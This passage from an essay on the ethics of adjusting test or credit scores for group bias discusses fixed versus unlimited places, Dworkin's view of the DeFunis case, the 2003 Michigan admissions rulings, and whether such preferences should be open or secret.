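Selectors can raise the worse-off group without taking places from others when the number of places is not fixed. A hospital can order more scans, a lender with enough capital can approve more borrowers, and an employer can interview everyone above a minimum standard. This is impossible with exactly 100 jobs, because full repair then selects the same people whichever group's scores change. The 31 men lose their places even if the repair is called "levelling up".

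When the number of jobs is fixed, the objection to score repair is about who should bear the loss. Filling the same 100 jobs with different people is not levelling down in Parfit's sense, because 31 women gain. An employer would level down only if it left jobs empty rather than give them to men.

Lowering a group's scores is sometimes right even when places are unlimited. If a credit model overstates men's ability to repay by 8 points, correcting the scores denies some men loans that many of them would have struggled to repay.

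### Should the preference be open?

Dworkin discussed a proposal very close to score repair. In the DeFunis case, Justice William Douglas had suggested that a law school could grade minority applicants' aptitude tests differently if experience showed that the tests measured their ability less well. Dworkin thought a school would be "devious" if it used this technique deliberately to get the same result as an open preference. He thought the moral question was whether the open preference was just, and that changing the grading could not settle it. He was equally critical of the idea that a university should pursue a racial goal through criteria that do not mention race, calling it a recommendation of hypocrisy.

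American law has sometimes favored discretion over fixed rules. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's automatic points for minority applicants and, on the same day, upheld the university law school's method of considering each file as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law school's admissions director often checked daily reports on the racial make-up of the incoming class, and the two methods had similar results.

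A secret preference is less likely to provoke resentment, because colleagues cannot hold it against anyone if they do not know about it. The American job-test adjustment, for example, did not last long after a newspaper obtained its conversion tables. But secrecy also prevents the people a policy disadvantages from arguing against it. It gives the beneficiaries little protection once the policy leaks, because nobody then knows how large the preference was or who received it.

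An open score repair would avoid many of these problems. The employer could announce the adjustment before people applied, keep the raw scores and give the reason for each part. In the earlier case where 5 points of an 8-point gap were measurement bias, the employer would say that it added 5 points to correct the test and 3 because it wanted to hire more women. A rejected man could then dispute the evidence that the test was biased by 5 points, or the justification for adding the other 3.
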